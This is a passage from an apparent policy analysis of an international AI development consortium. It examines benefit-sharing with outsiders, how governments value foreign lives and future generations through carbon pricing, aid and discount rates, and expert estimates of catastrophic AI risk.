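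The plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profits and all 184 UN members outside the founding group shared the reserve. Together they would receive $100 billion a year, or about $13 per person. India would get about $10 billion, or $7 per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get about $270 million, or $27,000 per person, almost all of it from the half divided equally.

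Even so, a tenth of the equity would give outsiders much less than a tenth of the benefits. If the project kept 32% of AI's total value as profit, the reserve would give outsiders about 3% of that value and reduce the members' share only from 62% to 59%. The price and quality of outsiders' access to the models would probably matter more to them than their dividends.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit AI developers in advance to donating a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the 2013 race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away and w the developers' dislike of the causes that receive it, where 0 means that they value the donation as much as winning and 1 that they consider it as bad as a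 disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between developers by:

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

If developers give away half the prize to causes they fully support, enmity halves. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e and µ both starting at 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. If w is 0.5, the chance falls only to 52%. Sharing helps because a team loses less if its rival wins the race.

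A consortium with no rival would not get this benefit, because it would have no race to lose. In the 2013 model, a developer loses only the prize in a disaster, so giving away part of it makes success less valuable to a lone developer but doesn't change how much safety that developer chooses. Sharing would make such a consortium more cautious only if a catastrophe would also destroy things its members already have, such as their lives and wealth.

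*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. A consortium could share money without weakening its monopoly. Sharing large amounts of computing power might give outsiders more independence, but it would be harder to reconcile with a ban on rival training runs.

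Outsiders would also have to trust the members to keep their promises after the technology had made them much stronger. Bova and colleagues report that O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company with windfall profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A group of powerful states would be even harder to sue. Forethought's draft treaty is due for replacement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so outsiders could have to renegotiate their share when they had the least bargaining power.

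### Why sharing makes outsiders less cautious

The earlier decision rule shows how sharing the benefits affects both groups. The table uses the same losses as the main example and changes only how the benefits are divided.

| Members' share of benefits | Highest risk members accept | Highest risk outsiders accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| 72% | 28.6% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 18.2% | 7.7% |
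| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

If the members gave away a tenth of their benefits, their share would fall from 80% to 72%, but their limit would change little. They would have to give away three-quarters of their benefits to reach the world's limit of 10%. Every transfer also increases how much risk outsiders would accept, because outsiders would then lose something if the consortium held back.

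The same thing happens with pauses. Suppose again that a delay would reduce the world's benefits by 30%. When the members keep 80% of the benefits, outsiders want a pause if it would cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. When the members keep 40%, outsiders want one only if it would cut the risk by more than 2.3 points. The members' threshold falls from 9.2 to 5.5 points, so they become more willing to pause while outsiders become less willing.

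This is not necessarily a bad result, since outsiders who gained nothing would reject some risks that were worth taking for the world as a whole. But a poor government that depended on dividends from new models would lose income during a pause and might press the consortium to resume. It would have less reason to do so if it received fixed payments that continued through a pause, or cheap access to models that the consortium had already found safe.

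A bargain between members and outsiders does not protect future generations. In the earlier example, counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk to 1.1%. Members and outsiders who had divided the benefits in proportion to their losses would still all agree to go ahead at a risk of 8%.

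## How much do governments count the lives of foreigners?

Members that kept most of AI's benefits might still hold back if they cared enough about people abroad. In the main example, giving outsiders half the weight of citizens lowered the members' limit from 30.8% to 14.3%, but giving them a tenth lowered it only to 24.6%. Governments rarely state such a weight, so we have to infer it from their policies that affect people in other countries.

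### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate policy is a close comparison, because a country that burns fossil fuels gets most of the benefit while the damage spreads around the world. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) defines the social cost of carbon as the present value, in dollars, of the net damage worldwide from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. When an agency proposes a rule that would reduce emissions, it can multiply this value by the number of tonnes avoided and count the result as a benefit.

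The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the American figure has changed. In 2010 a working group under President Obama published global estimates, including $50 for a tonne emitted in 2030. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and EPA began to count only damage inside the United States. For a 2019 rule on power plants, it used values between $1 and $8. President Biden brought back the global estimates in 2021.

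These figures use different emission years, price levels and discount rates (the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future damage), so $50 and $8 are not directly comparable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made a fairer comparison in 2020, using the same discount rate for both figures, and found that the domestic figure was about one-seventh of the global one. Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* attributes a fall from $51 to $7 both to excluding damage abroad and to giving future harm less weight. GAO's comparison suggests that excluding damage abroad explains nearly all of that fall.

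A gap this large can determine whether a rule survives. A rule that costs industry $30 for each tonne it prevents passes a test at $51 a tonne but fails one at $7. The Congressional Research Service says the lower estimates contributed to several decisions to repeal or revise earlier rules.

EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) raised the global figure to about $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The Biden administration had been using $51, according to E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*. The increase came from newer climate and economic models and a lower discount rate, not from greater concern for foreigners, since both figures include damage abroad. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raises the cost of the same tonne from $120 to $340, according to the table in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

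Even in the global figure, EPA valued deaths abroad in proportion to each country's income per person, so it did not count all lives equally. As in the earlier extinction example, this makes harm to poor outsiders look smaller.

### From a global figure to none

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). Agencies should consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required, and should look only at domestic effects unless the law demanded more. Even when they had to measure emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the damage. Clark argued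 that the uncertainties were too great and that such figures would mislead the public.

Read literally, this gives climate losses a money value of zero for foreigners and Americans alike. In January 2026, EPA also stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that cutting ordinary air pollution (fine particles and ozone) would prevent, as Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules*, though EPA said it still considered those health effects. Most of the people who breathe that pollution are Americans, so a zero in 2026 is weak evidence of how the government weighs foreigners against citizens. The 2017–2020 figures are better evidence, because EPA then valued domestic damage and deliberately left out damage abroad.

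EPA has also reduced its overall role in climate policy. In February 2026, Trump announced that EPA was reversing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for much of its climate regulation, according to Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*. EPA later repealed part of its carbon standards for power plants (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, 2026).

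### Whose losses official guidance counts

American agencies take their general rules for cost-benefit analysis from Circular A-4, a guide from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies were to focus on domestic effects under the 2003 version, which was still in force when the office proposed changes in 2023 (Hay and Xie, *Circular A-4*, 2023). The 2023 revision recommended global estimates for greenhouse gases. The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, 14 months after it was completed (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025). Trump's energy order now requires agencies that evaluate global effects to report them separately from domestic costs and benefits (*Federal Register*, 2025).

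The British Treasury's equivalent, the Green Book, also focuses on effects at home. Its 2003 edition said that officials should identify effects on people abroad separately if those effects might change the conclusion, and that a proposal should generally not go ahead if it left the United Kingdom worse off, even if the total benefit was positive. Officials who appraise foreign aid, however, count the benefits in the countries that receive it.

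Some governments give foreigners more weight in climate policy. Canada adopted new carbon values in 2023 that closely followed EPA's global estimates. Germany's environment agency recommended valuing emissions in 2020 at €195 a tonne, based on damage worldwide. It also gave more weight to a euro lost by a poor person than by a rich one, which partly corrects the bias in EPA's method. Britain values emissions by what it would cost to meet its own climate targets. Its figure therefore shows how much it will pay for cuts that help everyone, but does not directly measure harm to foreigners.

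### Why a selfish government might count everyone

Defenders of counting only domestic lives argue that a government's mandate comes from its citizens, who elect it, pay its taxes and bear the cost of its rules, and that other governments look after their own people. This argument works best when those other governments can protect their citizens. It is much weaker for a danger that crosses borders, because a foreign government may have no power over the activity that causes it.

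The Congressional Research Service describes two arguments for counting climate damage worldwide that appeal to American self-interest. First, damage abroad can also hurt Americans, perhaps through trade or conflict, and a purely domestic figure may miss this harm. Second, if the United States cuts its emissions, other countries may cut theirs, which would benefit Americans. Critics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

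In the earlier model of ten identical countries, reciprocity could give a selfish government reason to count the damage its pollution does abroad. A country that cuts pollution as though it counted the damage to all ten ends up 40.5 worse off if no other country follows. Each country that does follow spares it 9 in damage, so it comes out ahead if at least five of the other nine do so. A government that placed no value on foreign lives would therefore still adopt the global figure if it expected at least five others to follow.

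A government that counts global damages is therefore not necessarily altruistic, and one that counts only domestic damages might be trying to push other governments into a treaty rather than showing indifference to foreigners. Even so, the weight the United States gives to foreign losses has swung between zero and full money value with each change of administration since 2017. An AI consortium could last for decades, and it might drop a promise to count outsiders' losses after its largest member's next election.

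### Soldiers, civilians and disaster victims

Outside climate policy, American practice varies even more. *Valuing Foreign Lives* (Rowell and Wexler 2014) examined how US officials trade domestic resources against lives abroad. Rowell later wrote that most domestic regulation valued foreign lives at zero, while the armed forces valued wounded enemy fighters as highly as Americans. Disaster aid and court-awarded damages fell in between. Rowell and Wexler found no principle behind these differences and no sign that officials in one field knew what those in another were doing.

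The equal treatment of wounded fighters does have a legal source in the Geneva Conventions, which require armies to treat the wounded according to medical need, whichever side they fought on. Every army wants its own wounded to be treated well by the enemy, so this rule, too, rests partly on reciprocity. Governments can therefore bind themselves to count foreigners equally for a narrow purpose, at least when each side has something to gain.

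Payments to foreign civilians imply a much lower weight. According to Gregory (2020), in *The costs of war*, coalition forces spent more than $50 million over two decades on condolence payments in Afghanistan and Iraq. American forces commonly capped the payment for a death at $2,500, while the family of an American soldier who died on duty received $100,000. The two payments had different purposes, and condolence money was offered as sympathy rather than compensation, so the 40-to-1 ratio is an imperfect measure of how much each life counted. Gregory argues that strategy increasingly shaped the programme as commanders realised that civilian deaths were harming their campaign.

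Official practice may understate how much citizens care about foreigners. Dana (2010) points out in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* that American cost-benefit analysis has traditionally left out even the losses Americans feel when foreigners suffer. Surveys suggest that these losses are above zero. Rowell and Wexler propose counting them by valuing foreign lives at what a country's own residents would pay to protect them. A consortium that adopted this rule would give outsiders some weight without going beyond its mandate, though the weight would depend on how generous its members' citizens were.

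### What foreign aid implies

Foreign aid allows a more systematic estimate. Suppose an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for a poor foreigner as for an American. A government that gave their welfare equal weight would keep sending money abroad until an extra dollar did the same good for each. If it stops while the ratio is still 100, it is acting as though the foreigner's welfare mattered a hundredth as much. It might instead believe that 99% of the money would never arrive. Aid data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

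*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) applies this reasoning to 118 countries. It models how people with different earning power would work and spend under various tax systems, then calculates the tax a world government would choose if it gave everyone equal weight and accounted for high taxes discouraging work. Under that tax, the average American would send $16,432 a year abroad. Actual American aid in 1998 was $33 per person.

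To explain the difference, Kopczuk and colleagues multiply the weight on a foreigner's welfare by the share of aid that arrives. If b is the weight and a is the share wasted, the government stops giving when:

(1 − a)b = benefit of a dollar at home / benefit of a dollar abroad

They adjust the result for differences in living costs. On average, the weight on a foreigner's welfare is 16% of the weight on an American's. It is 0.35% for people in India and 0.05% for people in Ethiopia. If 5% of the aid reached Ethiopians and the rest was wasted, the weight on their welfare would be 1%.

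These numbers depend on how strong a preference for equality the model assumes. When Kopczuk and colleagues vary that assumption, the figure for India ranges from 2.35% down to 0.01%. Their average also needs careful reading because the 82% figure for France is only an upper limit, as the United States sends France no aid.

Under our decision rule, a weight of 16% would lower the members' limit from 30.8% to 22%. India's 0.35% would lower it only to 30.5%, almost the same as if outsiders did not count. Aid may be a poor guide to such a decision, because it measures willingness to help, and many people think a government has a stronger duty not to cause harm. That suggests governments might give foreigners more weight when deciding about harm they would cause themselves. The carbon figures concern that kind of harm, though, and EPA's domestic estimates gave damage abroad no weight.

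### The aid cuts and PEPFAR

In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, after cancelling most of the agency's programmes. Britain announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. In the *Lancet* that year, Daniella Medeiros Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues compared death rates across countries that had received different amounts of American aid. They projected that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. In the *Lancet Global Health* in 2026, Rasella's group analysed cuts by other donors as well, and projected 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if cuts were mild and 22.6 million if they were severe.

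These totals are uncertain because countries that receive more American aid often differ in other ways, and other donors or local governments might replace some of the money. A narrower study in the *Lancet HIV* (2025) projected 0.8 to 2.9 million additional deaths from HIV by 2030 because of cuts by the largest donors. Even 0.8 million is a very large number of deaths for rich countries to risk. But officials who consider most aid wasteful would not accept the projections, so the cuts may reflect doubt that the aid saves lives as well as indifference to the people who would die.

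The strongest evidence that governments do count the lives of foreigners is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV that President George W. Bush started in 2003. The US government has spent more than $110 billion on it and credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. An independent study by Eran Bendavid and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2012, found that it had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths in nine African countries between 2004 and 2008. PEPFAR also kept support in Congress, which removed a proposed $400 million cut to the programme from a package of spending cuts in July 2025.

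PEPFAR shows that the American government gives foreign lives some weight, but not that it gives them much. By the government's own figures, the programme paid about $4,400 for each life it saved. American agencies spend on the order of $10 million to prevent one expected death at home. A government that gave a foreign life one part in 2,000 of the weight of an American life would still have found PEPFAR worth funding. Stopping at a danger threshold would cost a consortium far more.

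### What joining a consortium would change

Consortium members might come to give weight to the lives of one another's citizens. Each member would have representatives who could object to risks that fell on their own citizens, and repeated bargaining would give the others a reason to listen. European Union spending gives a rough measure of how far this can go. The EU's 2021–27 budget set aside about €392 billion for cohesion policy, which mainly supports poorer regions inside the Union, and about €80 billion for its main fund for the rest of the world. That is roughly €870 for each EU citizen and €12 for each person in developing countries. These figures exclude national aid budgets, and the difference reflects bargaining as well as sympathy, since richer members support cohesion spending partly in return for an open market.

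If the members of an AI consortium counted the lives of one another's citizens, they would close only a small part of the gap. If benefits again follow national output and deaths follow population, the United States acting alone would accept a risk of up to about 41%. MacAskill's nine founding states would still accept about 34% if they gave one another's citizens equal weight, far above the world's limit of 10%.

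A monopoly would also remove the best selfish reason for counting harm to outsiders. In climate policy, Americans gain when China or India cuts emissions, so the United States can offer to count harm to those countries in return for cuts. Outsiders who had agreed not to build frontier AI would pose no comparable danger that they could offer to reduce. Some could still trade chips, minerals or continued compliance with the ban for more caution from the consortium, but the poorest countries would usually have little to offer.

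## How much do governments count people not yet born?

People not yet born can offer a consortium nothing in return for more caution, which is even less than the poorest outsiders might offer. They depend on how much weight present governments choose to give them. Governments state part of that weight openly in their rules for cost-benefit analysis, which set a discount rate for future costs and benefits.

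### What discounting does to a future death

At a discount rate r, an event t years from now has a present weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. At 3%, a death next year counts for 97% of a death today. The reduction compounds, so a death in 100 years counts for about 5%. If a leaking waste dump would kill 1,000 people a century from now, an analyst using that rate would count those deaths as equivalent to 52 deaths today.

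| Discount rate | Weight of one death in 100 years | Weight of one death in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.0012 (1 in 870) | 0.0000013 (1 in 750,000) |
| 3% | 0.052 (1 in 19) | 0.0027 (1 in 370) |
| 2% | 0.14 (1 in 7) | 0.019 (1 in 52) |
| 1.5% | 0.23 (1 in 4.4) | 0.051 (1 in 20) |

In the earlier example, counting future generations raised the world's loss from 9 to 90 and lowered its acceptable risk from 10% to 1.1%. Suppose the extra loss of 81 would fall on people living 100 years from now. Discounting at 3% a year shrinks it to about 4, and the acceptable risk rises to 7%. With a discount rate of 7%, the extra loss is close to zero, and the acceptable risk is 9.9%.

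### The rates now in force

American agencies again follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. Under this version, agencies should calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects what savers earn on long-term government debt, and the 7% rate reflects the average return on private investment, which society gives up when a rule diverts money from it. Agencies may add a lower rate if a rule has important effects on later generations. The 2023 version had a default rate of 2%, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Biden Administration Updates Guidance for Evaluating Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Safeguards*.

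Britain lowers its discount rate for more distant years, partly because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Until 2026 the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury. Since 2018 the present-value calculations had also stopped at 125 years, so a death in year 126 had no present value.

Chancellor John Healey cut the first of these rates to 3% in his 2026 Budget, following an independent review. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) also recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, with a separate analysis of people's welfare beyond that. The university's announcement confirms the 3% rate but not the later rates. Under the full recommended schedule, £100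 of damage in 100 years would count as about £8 today, compared with £5 under the old schedule.

### Whether the reasons apply to lives

The Treasury built its old rate of 3.5% from a standard formula:

r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is impatience (0.5%), g is expected growth in consumption per person (2%), and μ, set at 1, measures how quickly extra money becomes worth less to people as they grow richer. L, a further 1%, was an allowance for catastrophe.

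Growing wealth is a good reason to discount money. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra £100 will matter less to them. But a richer person's death is no less bad. British officials partly accepted this by using a lower rate for risks to life and health. For flood defences, that rate started at 1.5% and fell to 1.071% after 75 years, according to *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*. A death in 100 years then counted about 28% as much as a death today.

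Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the separate health rate and instead letting the money value of health rise over time, with about 2% a year as an acceptable default. Under their full schedule, a death in 100 years would count about 56% as much as a death today. The table above holds the value of a life constant, so it overstates the effect of discounting wherever analysts raise that value as incomes grow.

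Impatience is harder to defend as a reason to discount other people's lives. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the health economist Matthew Taylor explains that people generally prefer to have good experiences sooner. That preference is about their own experiences, so it doesn't follow that a stranger's death matters less because the stranger was born later. At 0.5% a year, discounting for impatience alone gives a death in 100 years 61% of the weight of a death today. Freeman and Groom keep this part of the rate at 0.5%, though they report that some approaches to welfare set it at zero.

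The third reason is that society might end before a benefit arrives. If the whole 1% allowance were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But the old guidance combined existential risk with individual deaths and the chance that a project became obsolete, without giving a figure for each. Discounting for extinction makes sense when a government decides whether to build a bridge that nobody may be around to use. But it can't excuse a consortium for causing the extinction, because the more dangerous its project was, the less it would have to care about the future.

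Freeman and Groom keep the 1% for a different reason: most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well. For projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend an overall starting rate of 1.5%. A pause at a danger threshold would arguably qualify for that rate.

The review lowered Britain's headline discount rate mainly to reflect slower expected growth and the possibility of rare economic disasters. It did not change the part of the rate that reflects impatience, so the cut does not show that the government has become more concerned about future people. The Treasury presented the cut as part of its plans to increase investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026).

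### People who would never be born

Even with a discount rate of zero, official analysis would not count everyone an extinction would affect. Discounting reduces how much future harm to people who will exist counts. But an extinction would also prevent people from existing, and cost-benefit analysis normally gives that loss no value.

If everyone died today, an analyst would count about 8.2 billion deaths. About 130 million babies are born each year, so the extinction would also prevent roughly 13 billion births over the next century, but the analyst would not count these. In our example, the analyst would leave out the extra loss of 81, and the world's acceptable risk would return to 10%.

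This omission arises because the value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices of living people, and nobody can observe what a person who never exists would have paid for safety. Climate models do count harm to people born centuries from now, but they generally take population forecasts as given, so they don't measure what the world would lose if those people were never born.

Governments may be right to leave these people out. On a person-affecting view, never being born harms nobody. Counting them would also have strange results for ordinary policy. Contraception and girls' education would appear to destroy enormous numbers of lives, because they lower birth rates.

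The philosopher Derek Parfit nevertheless thought extinction was a special case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. A method that counts only deaths would instead make the difference between peace and the first war 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

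### A public good across generations

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Reducing such a risk is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they help pay for it. Bostrom points out that the benefits extend to other countries and all later generations, so the people who pay receive only a small part of them.

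Suppose a precaution costs 100 and is worth 40 to a consortium's members, 40 to outsiders and 1,000 to future generations. The members alone would refuse to pay for it. If every state joined, they would still refuse, because the precaution is worth only 80 to people now alive. A larger consortium can solve the free-riding problem between countries, as in a pollution treaty, but future generations cannot join it or help pay.

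Governments can make future generations pay part of the cost. The philosopher John Broome has argued that the present generation could cut its carbon emissions without an overall sacrifice if it left its successors less of other kinds of wealth. In our example, the members could borrow most of the 100 and leave the debt to future taxpayers, who would still gain far more than they paid.

Borrowing would work well to fund safety research or compensate investors during a pause, but it would not help a patient who died waiting for a cure that AI might have found. The more of a pause's burden consists of lost lives, the less of it a consortium can pass on by borrowing.

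### A million years at Yucca Mountain

American rules for nuclear waste are the best evidence that governments consider the far future. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to study for a permanent underground store of highly radioactive waste. In 2001 the EPA limited a nearby resident's radiation dose from the store to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. The limit applied for 10,000 years.

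Nevada and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the limit ended too soon. Congress had told EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found in 1995 that the highest doses might come after 10,000 years and that scientists could assess the site for about a million years. A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004. In 2008, EPA kept the original limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year for the rest of the million years.

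An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could not have produced these rules, because at a 3% discount rate a death 10,000 years from now counts about 4 × 10⁻¹²⁹ as much as a death today. EPA avoided this calculation by setting a maximum radiation dose. The limit was legally binding, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not license a waste repository that was expected to exceed it.

The rules require less of the present generation than the million-year period suggests. They allow people in the distant future to be exposed to almost seven times the radiation dose allowed in the first 10,000 years. In 2008 the Energy Department projected that the average peak dose would be about 2 millirem a year, so it expected to meet both limits comfortably. Opposition from Nevadans who were already alive and could vote stopped the project. The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010, and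 the waste remains at power stations and other sites around the country.

A consortium could adopt a similar rule by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe that no expected benefit could override. This would protect future generations without the members having to agree on how much future lives are worth. But while analysts can study how water moves through rock, they have no comparably tested way to measure the danger from a new AI system.

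### What institutions for future generations can block

In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to take the interests of future people into account and to review progress in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to stop a project.

Wales has gone further with a 2015 law that requires its public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The law also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review these bodies' conduct and make recommendations. They must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway planned around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. She had no veto, though. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, made the decision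 and cited both the road's cost and its environmental damage.

Israel's parliament created a stronger office in 2001. Its commissioner for future generations could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote. Parliament did not appoint a successor when the commissioner's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the office. A consortium's members could abolish a similar office just as easily unless their treaty made this difficult.

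Courts have forced larger changes. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law set targets only up to 2030 and allowed such high emissions before then that people might later face drastic restrictions on their freedom. The court ordered parliament to set further targets by the end of 2022. Within months, parliament raised the emissions cut required by 2030 from 55% to 65% of the 1990 level and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

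The people who won were young but already born. The court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, although the constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. It also heard complaints from people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and found that Germany had not violated any duty to protect them. A similar court might stop a consortium from leaving a heavy burden to today's children, but give much less help to outsiders or people born a century later.

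In 1993, the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of unborn generations. It sent the case back to a lower court, where the plaintiffs did not pursue it, and the lawsuit did not lead to any licences being cancelled.

### How citizens value future lives

Voters might discount the future about as heavily as officials do. In the early 1990s, Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked roughly 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and ones that would save lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving 45 people in 100 years, which implies a discount rate of about 3.9% a year. Some respondents said better technology would provide other ways to save the future victims, so they may have doubted the numbers in the question rather than cared less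 about people born later.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2003 study, Shane Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, and most considered them equally bad. Such surveys are therefore weak evidence for any particular discount rate.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most participants thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference between losing most of humanity and losing all of it was greater than the difference between losing no one and losing most. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It reached about three-quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a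 long future much better than the present.

The deaths of people now alive seem to draw attention away from the people who would never be born. In a debate over whether to pause AI development, patients waiting for a cure could have the same effect.

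## Would decision-makers believe that the stakes are that large?

A government could give full weight to the interests of outsiders and future generations and still go ahead because it thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or would be less severe than others feared. The decision rule takes the probability of catastrophe and the size of the loss as given, but a consortium's leaders would have to act on their own estimates of both.

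### How much an underestimate matters

In the main example, a decision-maker that counts everyone equally accepts a risk of up to 10%. If it underestimates the risk by half, it will accept an actual risk of up to 20%. The table compares this error with others.

| Decision-maker | Highest actual risk accepted |
|---|---|
| Counts everyone and judges the danger correctly | 10% |
| Halves the weight on outsiders | 14.3% |
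| Halves the perceived loss | 18.2% |
| Halves the perceived probability | 20% |
| Ignores outsiders altogether | 30.8% |
| Ignores outsiders and halves the perceived probability | 61.5% |

Halving the perceived probability does more harm here than halving the weight on outsiders. This is true however members and outsiders divide the gains and losses, because halving the weight can at most double the odds of catastrophe that members accept. Exaggerating the danger also does harm, because a decision-maker that saw twice the real risk would stop at a real risk of 5% and give up systems worth having.

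### What experts and leaders estimate

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

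Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that it assigns different wordings at random, and that each produced a median of 5% or 10% that year. This addresses the concern about wording, but not the concern that people who fear AI are more likely to respond.

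Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what concerned them. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports expert forecasts of a narrower outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. So leaders who misjudged only the pace of progress could misjudge the danger by a factor of five. In our example, a decision-maker that estimated the risk at a fifth of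 its true level would accept an actual risk of 50%.

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people most like a consortium's officials: 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked in government. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Yet only 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 at 5% or more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Many of them evidently think people could lose control of AI without dying in large numbers.

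Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked what risk of catastrophe respondents would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above the level they would tolerate. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so people already interested in AI risk were probably more likely to answer.

Heads of AI laboratories disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put it at 10–25% and Elon Musk of xAI at about 20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey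 Hinton says 10–20% and adds that anyone who gives such a figure is guessing.

Political leaders rarely give a figure for the stakes. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the leaders who called in September 2026 for an international institution on frontier AI also said the technology "poses serious risks to safety and security" if governments and companies manage it badly. US Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence in September 2026 because he thought America should lead the race. His stated reason concerned rivals, so it shows little about how dangerous he thinks AI is.

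People's estimates of the danger also predict their behaviour poorly. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at over 50% and has stopped saving for retirement. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and still works at Google DeepMind, because he believes his work lowers the risk. Amodei and Musk can say that rivals would build the technology anyway. A consortium with a monopoly would not have that excuse, so its leaders' beliefs about the danger should affect its choices more.

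### Reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely

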